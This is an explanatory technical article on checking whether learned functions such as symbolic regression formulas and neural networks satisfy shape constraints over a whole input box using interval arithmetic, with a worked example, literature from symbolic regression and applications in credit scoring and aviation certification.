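# Checking whether a learned function satisfies constraints over a whole input domain using interval arithmetic

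## What is being checked, and why test points cannot settle it

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Each input is a range, and the result is a range that contains every value the calculation could produce from those inputs. Numerical analysts developed it in the middle of the twentieth century to keep track of rounding errors. It can also be used in machine learning to prove that a function fitted to data obeys a rule throughout a region of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried.

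A learned function here is a rule for turning numbers into a number, with details chosen by an algorithm to fit data. It may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a short formula from symbolic regression, which searches over the form of the formula as well as its constants. In both cases the algorithm is designed to fit the data closely, but people often know things about the right answer that the data do not show. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that estimates the value of a used car. If everything else about the car stays the same, the estimate should never go up as the kilometres driven increase. A model fitted to a small and noisy set of sales may break that rule somewhere, and its average error on those sales will not reveal it.

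### Boxes, images and slopes

A rule of this sort applies over a region of inputs, usually a box, in which each input varies independently within its own interval. For the car, the intervals might be 0 to 300,000 kilometres and 0 to 20 years. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle. The image of a function over a box is the exact set of values the function takes there, so a rule such as "the estimate is never negative" is a statement about the image.

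The rule about kilometres constrains the function's slope. A function is monotonic in an input if, as that input rises and the others stay fixed, the output either never falls or never rises. The partial derivative with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input alone changes. If it is zero or more at every point of a box, the output never falls there as the input rises. A shape constraint is a requirement on a function's values or partial derivatives that must hold at every point of a box.

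A small formula can stand in for the learned function:

f(x, y) = x³/3 − x²/2 + xy, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0.5, 1].

Suppose the requirement is that f never falls as x rises. The partial derivative with respect to x is x² − x + y. Its sign is not obvious, because the middle term lowers the slope while the other two raise it. School calculus is enough to show that the requirement holds on this box. That makes f a good test case, because anyone can compare what a method reports with the truth. A formula of fifty terms, or a network, usually can't be checked this way.

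### A fault that a thousand points miss

The obvious way to check the requirement is to compute the slope at many points in the box and look for a negative one. A single negative slope proves that the function violates the requirement, but positive slopes at every tested point do not prove that it satisfies the requirement everywhere. A slight change to the example shows how misleading such a test can be.

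If the box is widened so that y runs over [0.249, 1], the requirement fails, because the slope at (0.5, 0.249) is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.249 = −0.001. For a given y just below 0.25, the slope is negative only on an interval of x-values centred on 0.5, of width 2√(0.25 − y). Integrating this width from y = 0.249 to y = 0.25 gives an area of (4/3) × 0.001^(3/2), or about 0.000042. The whole box has area 0.751, so the slope is negative on only about 0.0056% of it. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random points all miss this region is (1 − 0.000056)^1000, or about 94.5%, so a test of that size would usually find no failures even though the function violates the requirement.

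A regular grid can also miss the fault. An 11 by 11 grid that includes the edges of the box has a point exactly at (0.5, 0.249) and finds the fault. A 16 by 16 grid has more than twice as many points but misses it, because its grid lines fall on either side of the bad strip. The tester could not tell from the test results which of these two situations applied.

Testing more points can expose smaller faults, but any fixed number of points can still miss a fault that is small enough. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) checked the formulas its algorithms had produced by sampling a million points for each problem, and counted a formula as bad if it failed at even one. A million points would almost certainly expose the fault above, but they would miss a fault a thousand times smaller with the same probability of 94.5%. The number of points needed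 to cover the domain also grows rapidly with the number of inputs. A grid with ten values per input needs a hundred points for two inputs and ten billion for ten. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason that sampled checks scale poorly with the dimension of the problem.

The slope of −0.001 on a sliver of the box is probably harmless in this example, but an error confined to a small region can still be large. A formula that divides by a quantity close to zero can rise or fall towards infinity in a very narrow band and look normal on both sides. Kronberger and colleagues found such spikes in many of the formulas that ordinary symbolic regression fitted to friction measurements.

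A better method than blind sampling is to search for the lowest slope by moving downhill from each starting point. On the widened box this works almost immediately, because the slope has a single valley. The slope of a complicated function can have many valleys, and a downhill search can end in one of them while a deeper one lies elsewhere. Finding the true minimum of a partial derivative is in general a non-linear optimisation problem. Haider and colleagues note that such problems are often NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows manageably with its size.

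Test points taken from real data also tend to cluster, leaving some regions thinly sampled. Gupta and colleagues trained models to rank videos on YouTube, with and without the requirement that the score rise with each of twelve features. On held-out click data, the unconstrained model was about half a percent better. In live use, where the models had to rank all videos and not just those an earlier system had placed near the top, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the unconstrained model having lost monotonicity in the thinly sampled regions in exchange for accuracy in the crowded ones. If so, the click data contained few test points in the regions where the unconstrained model violated the constraint.

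For some functions, finitely many comparisons do settle the question. The models in that study interpolate between the entries of a look-up table, so a model rises with an input exactly when the entries rise along that direction. With five inputs and two entries per input, 80 comparisons prove monotonicity in all five. This works because the structure of the function fixes what happens between the entries. For an arbitrary formula or network, test points alone don't determine what happens between them. A proof from points would also need a bound on how much the slope can change from one point to the next, and that bound must itself hold at every point in a region.

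### Bounding every value at once

Interval arithmetic takes the whole box as input instead of single points. It computes an enclosure, which is an interval that must contain the function's whole image over the box but may be wider than that image. For monotonicity, the function to enclose is the partial derivative. Each operation in the formula, such as addition or multiplication, has a version that works on intervals, and a program applies these in the same order it would use to compute a single value. It then compares the enclosure with the requirement.

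Suppose the slope must be at least zero, and the enclosure of a function's slope over the box is [0.2, 3]. Every slope in the box lies in that interval, so none is negative. The computed bounds are therefore a certificate, a proof that the constraint holds at all the infinitely many points of the box. It rules out violations even in very small regions, because the enclosure covers those too.

Now say the enclosure comes out as [−0.3, 3]. This does not show that the slope is ever negative. The true lowest slope may be −0.3, or it may be 0.1 with the interval reaching too far down. To refute the constraint takes a counterexample, a single input at which it fails, such as the point (0.5, 0.249) above. Here sampling and downhill search come into their own, since any failure they turn up is conclusive. (If the whole enclosure lies below zero, every point in the box is a counterexample and there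 is no need to search.)

If the enclosure is too wide to prove the constraint and no counterexample has been found, the result is undecided. This reflects a limit of the method, and the function may still satisfy or violate the constraint. Undecided results are common because enclosures are often much wider than the images they contain, and much of the work in interval checking is resolving them into proofs or counterexamples.

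A method is sound if it never certifies a constraint that is false. Its certificates can then be trusted, but it may still fail to certify constraints that are true. A program that always answered "undecided" would be sound but useless, so a method's usefulness depends on how often it can certify functions that do satisfy the constraint. A certificate covers only the function and the box used in the calculation, so a certificate for y in [0.5, 1] does not show that the constraint holds at y = 0.249.

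### Optimistic and pessimistic checks

Many learning algorithms have to accept or reject thousands of candidate functions, so they must count an undecided case as either a pass or a fail. Researchers call these two policies optimistic and pessimistic, respectively. An optimistic check tests the constraint at a finite set of points and accepts the function if all of them pass. A pessimistic check computes guaranteed bounds and accepts the function only if the bounds prove the constraint.

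Sampling and interval enclosures err in opposite directions. The lowest and highest values in a sample always lie within the function's image, so a sample tends to make the range look narrower than it is, as Haider, De França and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression*. An enclosure always contains the whole image and usually extends beyond it. An optimistic check, which relies on samples, can therefore accept a function that violates the constraint, but its rejections are always correct. A pessimistic check, which relies on enclosures, may reject a valid function, but any function it accepts does satisfy the constraint. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) describes the asymmetry in these terms and adds that pessimistic methods often discard valid functions because their bounds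 are too wide.

Whether it is worse to accept a function that violates the constraint or to reject one that satisfies it depends on the application. If a person's safety depends on the constraint, a wrong acceptance may be disastrous, while a wrong rejection is a nuisance. In an exploratory search for a formula, rejecting the best candidate because of a loose bound may be worse.

Kronberger and colleagues credit the distinction between "optimistic" and "pessimistic" methods to the 2016 paper on look-up tables by Gupta and colleagues. In its survey of earlier work, that paper makes a somewhat different distinction, between methods that guarantee a monotonic function and methods that only encourage one. Some of the latter add a penalty during training whenever the output moves the wrong way between two chosen inputs. Gupta and colleagues observe that this generally ensures monotonicity for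 those pairs at most. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For example, a neural network with all positive weights and suitable units is guaranteed to be monotonic by construction, so nobody has to compute a bound to know it. However, building in monotonicity this way narrows the choice of functions, which may then fit the data less well. Interval checking leaves that choice open but requires a proof that the learned function satisfies the constraint.

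### From rounding errors to learned functions

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on learned functions. Reliable Computing's *Early Papers on Interval Computations* traces it from R. C. Young's algebra of many-valued numbers, through P. S. Dwyer's work on closed intervals, to M. Warmus, T. Sunaga and Ramon E. Moore. Moore was interested in the errors that arise in computer calculations. A bibliography at the software repository Netlib lists his 1959 report for the aerospace company Lockheed, *Automatic error analysis in digital computation*. His book *Interval Analysis* followed in 1966. Alefeld's *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis* credits the book with collecting the known results for the first time, both his own and others', and with pointing to many of the later applications.

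In error analysis, the input intervals are often tiny, about as wide as a rounding error or a measurement tolerance. A check on a learned function uses intervals as wide as the whole input box. The calculation is the same, but overestimation that hardly matters for tiny intervals can decide the outcome of the check when the intervals are this wide.

According to Kronberger and colleagues, Keijzer proposed using interval arithmetic in symbolic regression in 2003 to reject formulas that are undefined somewhere within the range of the data, for instance because they divide by zero or take the logarithm of a negative number. In 2021, Kronberger and colleagues extended the test to shape constraints in general by bounding the partial derivatives as well as the output. They chose the input box from prior knowledge rather than from the data, so that the constraints could cover regions without measurements.

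For neural networks, the corresponding technique is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. Mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, can also provide a proof. Haider and colleagues describe how Liu and others use it to check whether networks made of linear pieces are monotonic. If the check fails, Liu and others increase the penalty for violations and retrain the network.

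## Writing the requirement as inequalities over a box

A program can check a requirement such as "a car's price should not go up with its kilometres" only once it is written as a function, a box and an inequality that must hold at every point of the box. Most expectations about a learned function can be written as bounds on its output or on a first or second partial derivative. The second partial derivative with respect to x is the rate at which the slope in x changes as x rises. A function is convex in x if that slope never falls, and concave in x if it never rises, as when each extra unit of x adds less than the one before.

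| Requirement | Inequality at every point of the box | The same, rearranged as "at most zero" |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | f ≥ 0 | −f ≤ 0 |
| Output range from l to u | l ≤ f ≤ u | −f + l ≤ 0 and f − u ≤ 0 |
| Increasing in x | ∂f/∂x ≥ 0 | −∂f/∂x ≤ 0 |
| Decreasing in x | ∂f/∂x ≤ 0 | ∂f/∂x ≤ 0 |
| Convex in x | ∂²f/∂x² ≥ 0 | −∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 |
| Concave in x | ∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 | ∂²f/∂x² ≤ 0 |

The last column follows the general form that Kronberger and colleagues use for every constraint:

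s · Op(f) − c ≤ 0.

Here Op(f) is either f itself or a partial derivative of f with respect to one input, s is +1 or −1, and c is a threshold. With every requirement in this form, a program needs only one test, which encloses the left-hand side over the box and checks whether the upper end of the enclosure is zero or less. For example, "f is at least 2" takes s = −1 and c = −2. Writing c = 2 by mistake would test the weaker requirement that f is at least −2.

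Because the form takes one input at a time, it can't express requirements such as convexity in all inputs jointly, which also depends on the mixed derivatives. For example, the function xy has zero second derivative in x and in y, so it passes the convexity test for each input. But along the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), it rises from 0 to 1/4 and falls back to 0, which no jointly convex function can do.

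For the running example, suppose the requirement is that f stays between 0 and 1 and increases in both x and y. That makes four inequalities over the box x in [0, 1], y in [0.5, 1]:

- f ≥ 0: −(x³/3 − x²/2 + xy) ≤ 0
- f ≤ 1: x³/3 − x²/2 + xy − 1 ≤ 0
- f increasing in x: −(x² − x + y) ≤ 0
- f increasing in y: −x ≤ 0

Each of the four inequalities is checked separately. Certifying the whole requirement means proving all four, and a counterexample to any one inequality refutes the requirement.

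### Strict inequalities and tolerances

The fourth inequality allows a slope of zero, which matters in this example. The slope in y equals x, so it is zero along the edge x = 0, where f does not change with y. The example meets the requirement as written but would fail if the slope had to be greater than zero. The literature is not consistent on this point. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* defines monotonicity with strict inequalities in its table of constraints, but describes the same constraint in the text as a derivative that is zero or more.

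When the inequality allows a slope of zero, a constant function counts as both increasing and decreasing. If a flat response is unacceptable, a minimum slope such as ∂f/∂x ≥ 0.01 is better than a strict inequality, because a slope of 10⁻³⁰ would satisfy ∂f/∂x > 0 but be flat in practice.

A threshold can also be loosened to allow small violations. On the widened box of the previous section, with y down to 0.249, the lowest slope in x is −0.001, so the function fails "slope at least 0" but passes "slope at least −0.001". Whether such a tolerance is harmless depends on the units. For the used car, a tolerance of 0.001 euros per kilometre allows the estimate to rise by as much as 300 euros over 300,000 kilometres.

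The stated requirement should therefore include any tolerance. If the tolerance is hidden in the software, two programs can disagree without either being wrong, a problem that the annual competition for neural network verifiers had to address. Suppose the property is f ≤ 1 and the true maximum is 0.99995. One program proves the property. Another returns the input with output 0.99995, which counts as a violation if the judges allow an error of 10⁻⁴. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that both answers could in principle be correct under earlier rules, because relaxing the specification changes the problem. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes the property only if its input lies exactly within the specified region and the reference software shows an exact violation. A program whose counterexample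 works only to within 10⁻⁴ keeps its points, but that result does not count against a program that proved the property.

### Choosing the box

The simplest box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each input in the data. It takes no expertise to set up, but it makes the guarantee depend on which values are in the sample. A single mistyped odometer reading of three million kilometres stretches the box tenfold, and a car slightly older than any in the sample falls outside it. Limits from prior knowledge, such as a sensor's rated range, avoid both problems when they are available. In the friction problem of Kronberger and colleagues, such limits reached well beyond the pressures and temperatures in the training data.

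The constraints must suit the box, because many hold only in part of the input space. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* includes Newton's formula for the gravitational force between two bodies, with the first body's coordinates between 3 and 4 and the second's between 1 and 2. On that box, increasing any coordinate of the first body moves it away from the second, so the force falls. If the two ranges were swapped, the same change would bring the bodies closer, and the constraint would have to be reversed. Another test function in the paper falls with x when x is negative and rises when x is positive, so it has separate constraints for each side of zero. For Planck's formula for thermal radiation, the paper constrains the response to temperature but not to frequency. The radiation rises and then falls with frequency, so neither an increasing nor a decreasing constraint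 would hold everywhere.

Correlated inputs are harder to handle. A box lets age and distance vary independently, so the box for the used car includes a brand-new car that has already covered 300,000 kilometres. A learned function may satisfy the rule for every car that exists but break it in that corner of the box. The check will then correctly produce no certificate, and a search may return a genuine counterexample that matches no real car. The expert's rule may also make no sense for such inputs.

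One remedy is to cover the plausible region with several boxes, for instance up to 60,000 kilometres in the first year, up to 200,000 for ages one to five, and up to 300,000 after that. The certificate then covers the union of the three boxes. When one input is an exact function of another, as when a model receives both age and age squared, the program should substitute the formula before it computes bounds, since a box would otherwise pair an age of 2 with a square of 400. "Increasing in age" then refers to the combined effect of both inputs.

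Trimming the box is also risky, because a combination of input values absent from the data may be rare rather than impossible, and a function can do the most damage on rare inputs. Anyone who removes a corner should have a reason why those inputs cannot occur, or make the system reject them in use.

### Whole numbers, categories and comparisons

Some inputs, such as the number of previous owners of a car, take only whole-number values. Derivatives describe change over a continuous range, so for these inputs a difference replaces the derivative. The requirement that the price never rises with another owner becomes f(k + 1, z) − f(k, z) ≤ 0 for each k, where z stands for all the other inputs and ranges over their box. With zero to five owners, this gives five inequalities.

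Treating k as a real number and bounding the derivative is also sound, but it is stricter than the requirement. For example, k + sin(2πk) equals k at every whole number, so it increases by one at each step. Between whole numbers, however, its slope falls to 1 − 2π (about −5.3), so a derivative check would reject it.

Categories such as petrol, diesel and electric usually enter a model as three inputs, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. A box that let each input run from 0 to 1 would include a car that is fully petrol and fully diesel at once. The straightforward solution is to fix these inputs and run the check once for each category. If there are several categorical inputs, each combination of values needs its own run, so three inputs with five, four and three values need 60 runs. Monotonicity in a category is meaningful only if the categories have an order, such as poor, fair and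 good, in which case it can be expressed using the difference in output between neighbouring grades.

A difference uses the function twice in one inequality, which some software does not support. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing properties, could not express those that apply the same network more than once. Its developers released version 2.0 in 2026 to remove this and other limits. Symmetry, the requirement that f(x, y) = f(y, x), also uses the function twice. Kronberger and colleagues do not support symmetry constraints, but they refer to earlier work by Bladek and Krawiec that handles them with logical solvers instead of interval arithmetic.

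### Scaling and final transformations

Most learning software rescales its inputs, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The box must be rescaled the same way. Since the standard deviation is positive, rescaling preserves the sign of every slope, and a monotonicity check can run directly on the rescaled inputs. A minimum slope must be multiplied by the standard deviation, so 0.01 per kilometre becomes 0.01 times the standard deviation per rescaled unit. If a program scales the output by a factor fitted to the data, the sign of that factor must also be checked, because a negative factor turns an increasing function into a decreasing one.

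Many models end in a transformation that squeezes the output into a fixed range. The commonest is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. If the model is σ(g), the chain rule gives

∂σ(g)/∂x = σ(g) · (1 − σ(g)) · ∂g/∂x.

The first two factors are always positive, so the slope of the whole model has the same sign as the slope of g. A monotonicity check can therefore drop the sigmoid, or any other final function with a positive slope everywhere, and work on g alone. This also avoids a rounding problem. In double-precision arithmetic the sigmoid of 40 rounds to exactly 1, so the model looks flat there even though g is still rising.

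A range constraint on σ(g) can be rewritten as a constraint on g with a new threshold. For example, σ(g) ≤ 0.9 holds exactly when g ≤ ln 9, about 2.197. A convexity constraint can't be transferred to g in this way, because the sigmoid is convex below zero and concave above it.

### Friction plates and credit scores

In engineering, the requirement often comes from specialists who know the direction of an effect but have no formula for its size. Kronberger and colleagues used measurements from a standard friction-plate test that varies pressure, sliding velocity and temperature. The friction coefficient μ should fall as pressure p or temperature T rises, so the inequalities are ∂μ/∂p ≤ 0 and ∂μ/∂T ≤ 0. The most accurate of the unconstrained symbolic regression methods on the test data still produced formulas in which static friction rose slightly with pressure. However, imposing the constraints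 reduced accuracy.

Credit scoring is a common example of monotonicity in machine learning, since a score should not improve because the applicant has missed another payment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no general monotonicity requirement, but it does oblige lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is one practical argument for monotonic scores. If a lender cites too many missed payments when fewer would have lowered the applicant's score, the reason is misleading.

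The Act comes closest to a shape constraint in its treatment of age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, whom the implementing Regulation B defines as someone aged 62 or over. Under the regulation, part of the test is whether the elderly get a less favourable value than the most favoured younger group. For a general model, one way to write that part is

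f(a, z) − f(b, z) ≥ 0 for every age a of 62 or more, every adult age b below 62, and every z in the box.

This requirement compares two ages and is weaker than monotonicity. A score that fell between ages 30 and 50 and recovered by 62 could satisfy it. A lender who insisted on certifying that the score increases with age would be proving more than this part of the rule requires, and might reject a lawful model.

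### Aircraft equipment and the rules being written for it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace have studied proofs of this sort in a joint project, ForMuLA, and published the results in April 2023. They examined how formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software, could support the approval of machine learning. Their test case, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance crews on the ground. They demonstrated the methods on this network but concluded that the tools needed further development to scale to larger ones.

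The requirements included stability and monotonicity. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes stability as whether small disturbances of the input can cause large deviations in the output. Around a fixed input x₀, this becomes a range constraint. On a small box centred on x₀, the output must stay between f(x₀) − ε and f(x₀) + ε, where ε is the largest acceptable change. A requirement that says only "must be monotonic" would be ambiguous, because the network reads a window of successive measurements. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, point out that the term can refer to the sequence of an indicator's values over time rather than to how the life estimate responds to that indicator.

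To make the problem manageable, Kirov and colleagues replaced each of these global properties with a set of local ones around the test points. Each local proof covers only a small box around its test point, so the gaps between boxes remain unchecked and the properties are not proved over the whole input domain. They left bounding the error of this approximation to future work. Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the networks and example properties in *Benchmark* so that others could test their own tools on them.

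A full-domain proof is more realistic for simpler systems. Cofer, who works at Collins, proposed starting with networks that have a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. These ranges form a box. Engineers call it the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", so in aviation the choice of box is part of the safety case.

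A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing the detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting material to follow in mid-2027. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role in getting machine learning on board aircraft.

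EASA's rules are also at the proposal stage. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025. It sets out general standards for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

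## Bounding the function's output

A requirement such as 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 constrains the image of f, which is the set of values f takes over the domain. For most learned functions, nobody can write down the exact image. An interval that contains it, called an enclosure, is much easier to compute because it needs only an interval rule for each operation in the formula.

### Rules for single operations

All the rules follow from one definition. For an operation ∘, the interval [a, b] ∘ [c, d] consists of every result s ∘ t with s in [a, b] and t in [c, d]. For the four basic operations this gives:

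- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]
- [a, b] / [c, d] = [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

The lowest result of a subtraction is the lowest first number minus the highest second number, so the lower bound is a − d. Multiplication needs four products because a negative factor reverses the order. If t is fixed, s · t changes along a straight line as s moves, so its extremes lie at a and b. The same holds for t at c and d, so only the four combinations of ends need checking. For [−2, 3] · [4, 5], the products are −8, −10, 12 and 15, so the result is [−10, 15]. Multiplying only the two lower ends and the two upper ends would give [−8, 15], which excludes −2 · 5 = −10.

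Squares need a rule of their own. Keijzer, in *GP for Symbolic Regression*, a set of tutorial slides, takes x in [−2, 4] as an example. The product rule turns x · x into [−8, 16], because it lets the two factors differ and so includes −2 · 4. A rule for squaring returns [0, 16], which is exact. In general, for an even power n:

- [a, b]ⁿ = [0, max(aⁿ, bⁿ)] if [a, b] contains 0
- [a, b]ⁿ = [min(aⁿ, bⁿ), max(aⁿ, bⁿ)] otherwise

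Odd powers are simpler because they increase with x, so [a, b]ⁿ is [aⁿ, bⁿ]. The same rule works for any increasing function g, whose lowest value over [a, b] is g(a) and whose highest is g(b). Exponentials, logarithms, square roots and the sigmoid are all increasing, and so is tanh, an S-shaped function often used in neural networks. Tanh maps [−1, 2] to about [−0.76, 0.96]. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, extend the rule to functions of several inputs that never decrease when an input increases, such as the maximum of two numbers.

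Sine rises and falls, so its values at the ends of an interval don't always bound its values in between. Over [1, 2], the end values are sin 1 ≈ 0.841 and sin 2 ≈ 0.909, but the interval contains π/2 ≈ 1.571, where the sine is 1. A program that used only the end values would miss part of the image and could certify a constraint that the function violates. The maximum over [a, b] is 1 if the interval contains a peak, π/2 + 2πk for some integer k, and otherwise the larger of sin a and sin b. The minimum is −1 if the interval contains a trough, −π/2 + 2πk, and otherwise the smaller of the two. Any interval at least 2π long contains both, so the result is [−1, 1].

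### From single operations to a whole formula

Replacing every operation in a formula with its interval version gives the formula's natural interval extension. By the inclusion theorem, evaluating this extension over a box gives an interval that contains every value the function takes there, as long as every operation is defined over the box.

The proof treats the formula as a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, every other node is an operation on the nodes below it, and the root is the whole formula. The claim is that for any point p in the box, the ordinary value of each node at p lies in that node's interval.

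For any point p in the box, each node's value at p lies in the interval computed for that node. This holds at the leaves because an input's value at p lies in that input's interval, and a constant c has the interval [c, c]. For a node u ∘ v, if u(p) lies in the interval U and v(p) lies in the interval V, then u(p) ∘ v(p) lies in the node's interval, because the interval rule covers s ∘ t for every s in U and every t in V. The same argument applies to a node with a single input, such as exp. By induction, f(p) lies in the final interval at the root. Since p could be any point in the box, that interval contains the whole image.

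The proof only requires each rule's interval to contain all possible results, so a program can round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up without losing the guarantee. But the proof does not ensure that the final interval is narrow, because each rule also covers pairs s and t that no single point of the box produces.

The theorem is about a formula, and one function can have many formulas. For instance, x · x and x² are the same function but give different enclosures on [−2, 4]. Van Emden and Moa say in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* that few texts are careful about this. They found no definition in the literature that satisfied them of what it means for an expression to compute a function, so they supplied one that supports a rigorous proof.

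Shrinking the box never widens the enclosure, a property known as inclusion monotonicity. If U′ lies inside U and V′ lies inside V, every result s ∘ t from the smaller intervals is also a result from the larger ones, so U′ ∘ V′ lies inside U ∘ V. Applying this at each node in turn extends the inclusion to the root. A program that certifies a range on one box will therefore also certify it on every box inside it. The enclosure also approaches the image as the box narrows, but this is a separate theorem. Van Emden and Moa argue that only this second result should be called the fundamental theorem of interval analysis, and that the inclusion theorem belongs to interval arithmetic.

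### The running example

For f(x, y) = x³/3 − x²/2 + xy with x in [0, 1] and y in [0.5, 1], the calculation has seven steps.

| Expression | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | [0³, 1³] | [0, 1] |
| x³/3 | [0/3, 1/3] | [0, 1/3] |
| x² | [0, max(0², 1²)] | [0, 1] |
| x²/2 | [0/2, 1/2] | [0, 0.5] |
| x³/3 − x²/2 | [0 − 0.5, 1/3 − 0] | [−0.5, 1/3] |
| xy | products 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 | [0, 1] |
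| f | [−0.5 + 0, 1/3 + 1] | [−0.5, 4/3] |

The enclosure of f is therefore [−0.5, 1.33], to two decimals. The image is easy to find here because f never decreases on this box as x or y increases. Its minimum is f(0, 0.5) = 0 and its maximum is f(1, 1) = 1/3 − 1/2 + 1 = 5/6, so the image is [0, 0.83].

The function meets the requirement 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, so a search for a counterexample will find none. But the enclosure [−0.5, 1.33] extends below 0 and above 1, so it proves neither bound, and the requirement is undecided at this stage. The same enclosure would prove a looser requirement, such as −1 ≤ f ≤ 2.

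The lower bound of −0.5 comes from setting x to 1 in the term −x²/2 and to 0 in the other two terms, but x cannot have both values at once.

### Operations that have no value

The division rule excludes divisors whose interval contains zero. In 1/[−1, 2], the quotient grows without limit as the divisor approaches zero from above and falls without limit as it approaches from below. The possible results form two intervals, (−∞, −1] and [0.5, ∞). Some software returns both intervals, some returns the whole number line, and some reports an error. Any of these can be sound, but none gives finite bounds on the quotient.

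Square roots and logarithms can go wrong less visibly. If a program evaluates √x on [−1, 4] and ignores the negative inputs, it returns [0, 2], which gives no sign that any inputs were ignored. Van Emden and Moa deliberately adopt a convention of this kind. They treat each operation as a function that may be undefined at some inputs, so that its interval version always returns a set, even for division by zero. But the resulting interval bounds only the values that exist. A checker that relied only on [0, 2] would certify that √x stays between 0 and 2 on all of [−1, 4], even though √x is undefined for a fifth of that interval.

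A certificate must also establish that every operation is defined throughout the box. The simplest way is to withhold the certificate whenever an operation's input interval extends outside its domain. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) does this by marking a quotient as undefined if the divisor's interval contains zero, and a logarithm as undefined if the lower end of its input interval is zero or less.

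Such refusals can be mistaken. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) gives the example 1/(1 + x · x) on [−2, 2]. The product rule puts x · x in [−4, 4] and the denominator in [−3, 5], which contains zero, although the true denominator is never below 1. The squaring rule gives [1, 5] for the denominator and [0.2, 1] for the quotient, which are the exact ranges. Whether a program accepts this formula therefore depends on whether it recognises x · x as a square.

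### Rejecting formulas with hidden poles

Many symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and makes new ones by swapping parts between them (crossover) or changing parts at random (mutation). Eventually this produces a formula that divides by zero. Programs traditionally handled this with a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

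In his slides, Keijzer calls protected operators a bad idea because they protect a single point and not the region around it. Protected division returns 1 for 1/0 but still returns a million for 1/0.000001. The formula still has a pole, near which its values grow without limit, and the training data can easily have no points near it.

Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, replaced protected operators with an interval check and tested the change on 15 problems. As Pennachin and colleagues describe the method, it takes the range of each input from the training data, applies the interval rules to every new formula, and assigns an infinite error to any formula that might have a pole, so that the selection step discards it. Keijzer also used linear scaling, which replaces each formula f with a + b · f, choosing a and b to fit the data best,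 so that the search only needs to find the right shape.

Keijzer reported much better predictions from the two changes together. Pennachin and colleagues repeated the 15 problems and found that neither change was reliable on its own, so the interval check alone does not explain the improvement. They also describe later work in which other researchers estimated ocean phytoplankton concentrations from satellite measurements. The interval check slightly worsened the fit to the training data but prevented extreme errors on new data, whereas every method without it produced such errors in some runs.

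Keijzer did not use the intervals to check whether a formula's output stayed in a desired range, because the bounds seemed too wide to be useful. The running example shows why they might seem so. Ruling out a pole is less demanding, since the divisor's interval only has to exclude zero.

Dick examined how the interval check affects the search. One test problem was to rediscover x₁ raised to the power x₂, with both inputs in [0, 1], from 20 random points. With ordinary, unprotected operators and no interval check, 82 of 100 runs failed to find a meaningful solution. Protected operators also failed on this problem. With the interval check, the formulas predicted new points much better but fitted the training data more slowly.

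Progress was slower because crossover and mutation kept producing undefined formulas, and their share of the population hardly fell over 250 generations. Each one took a place that a usable formula could have had, so the search effectively had a smaller population.

Some runs without the check found the formula exp(x₂ · log x₁), which equals the target wherever x₁ is above zero. The interval check always rejects this formula because the range of x₁ includes zero and log 0 is undefined. The rejection is correct for that input range, but it discards a nearly perfect answer. A user who knew that x₁ never falls below 0.001 could start its interval there and keep the formula.

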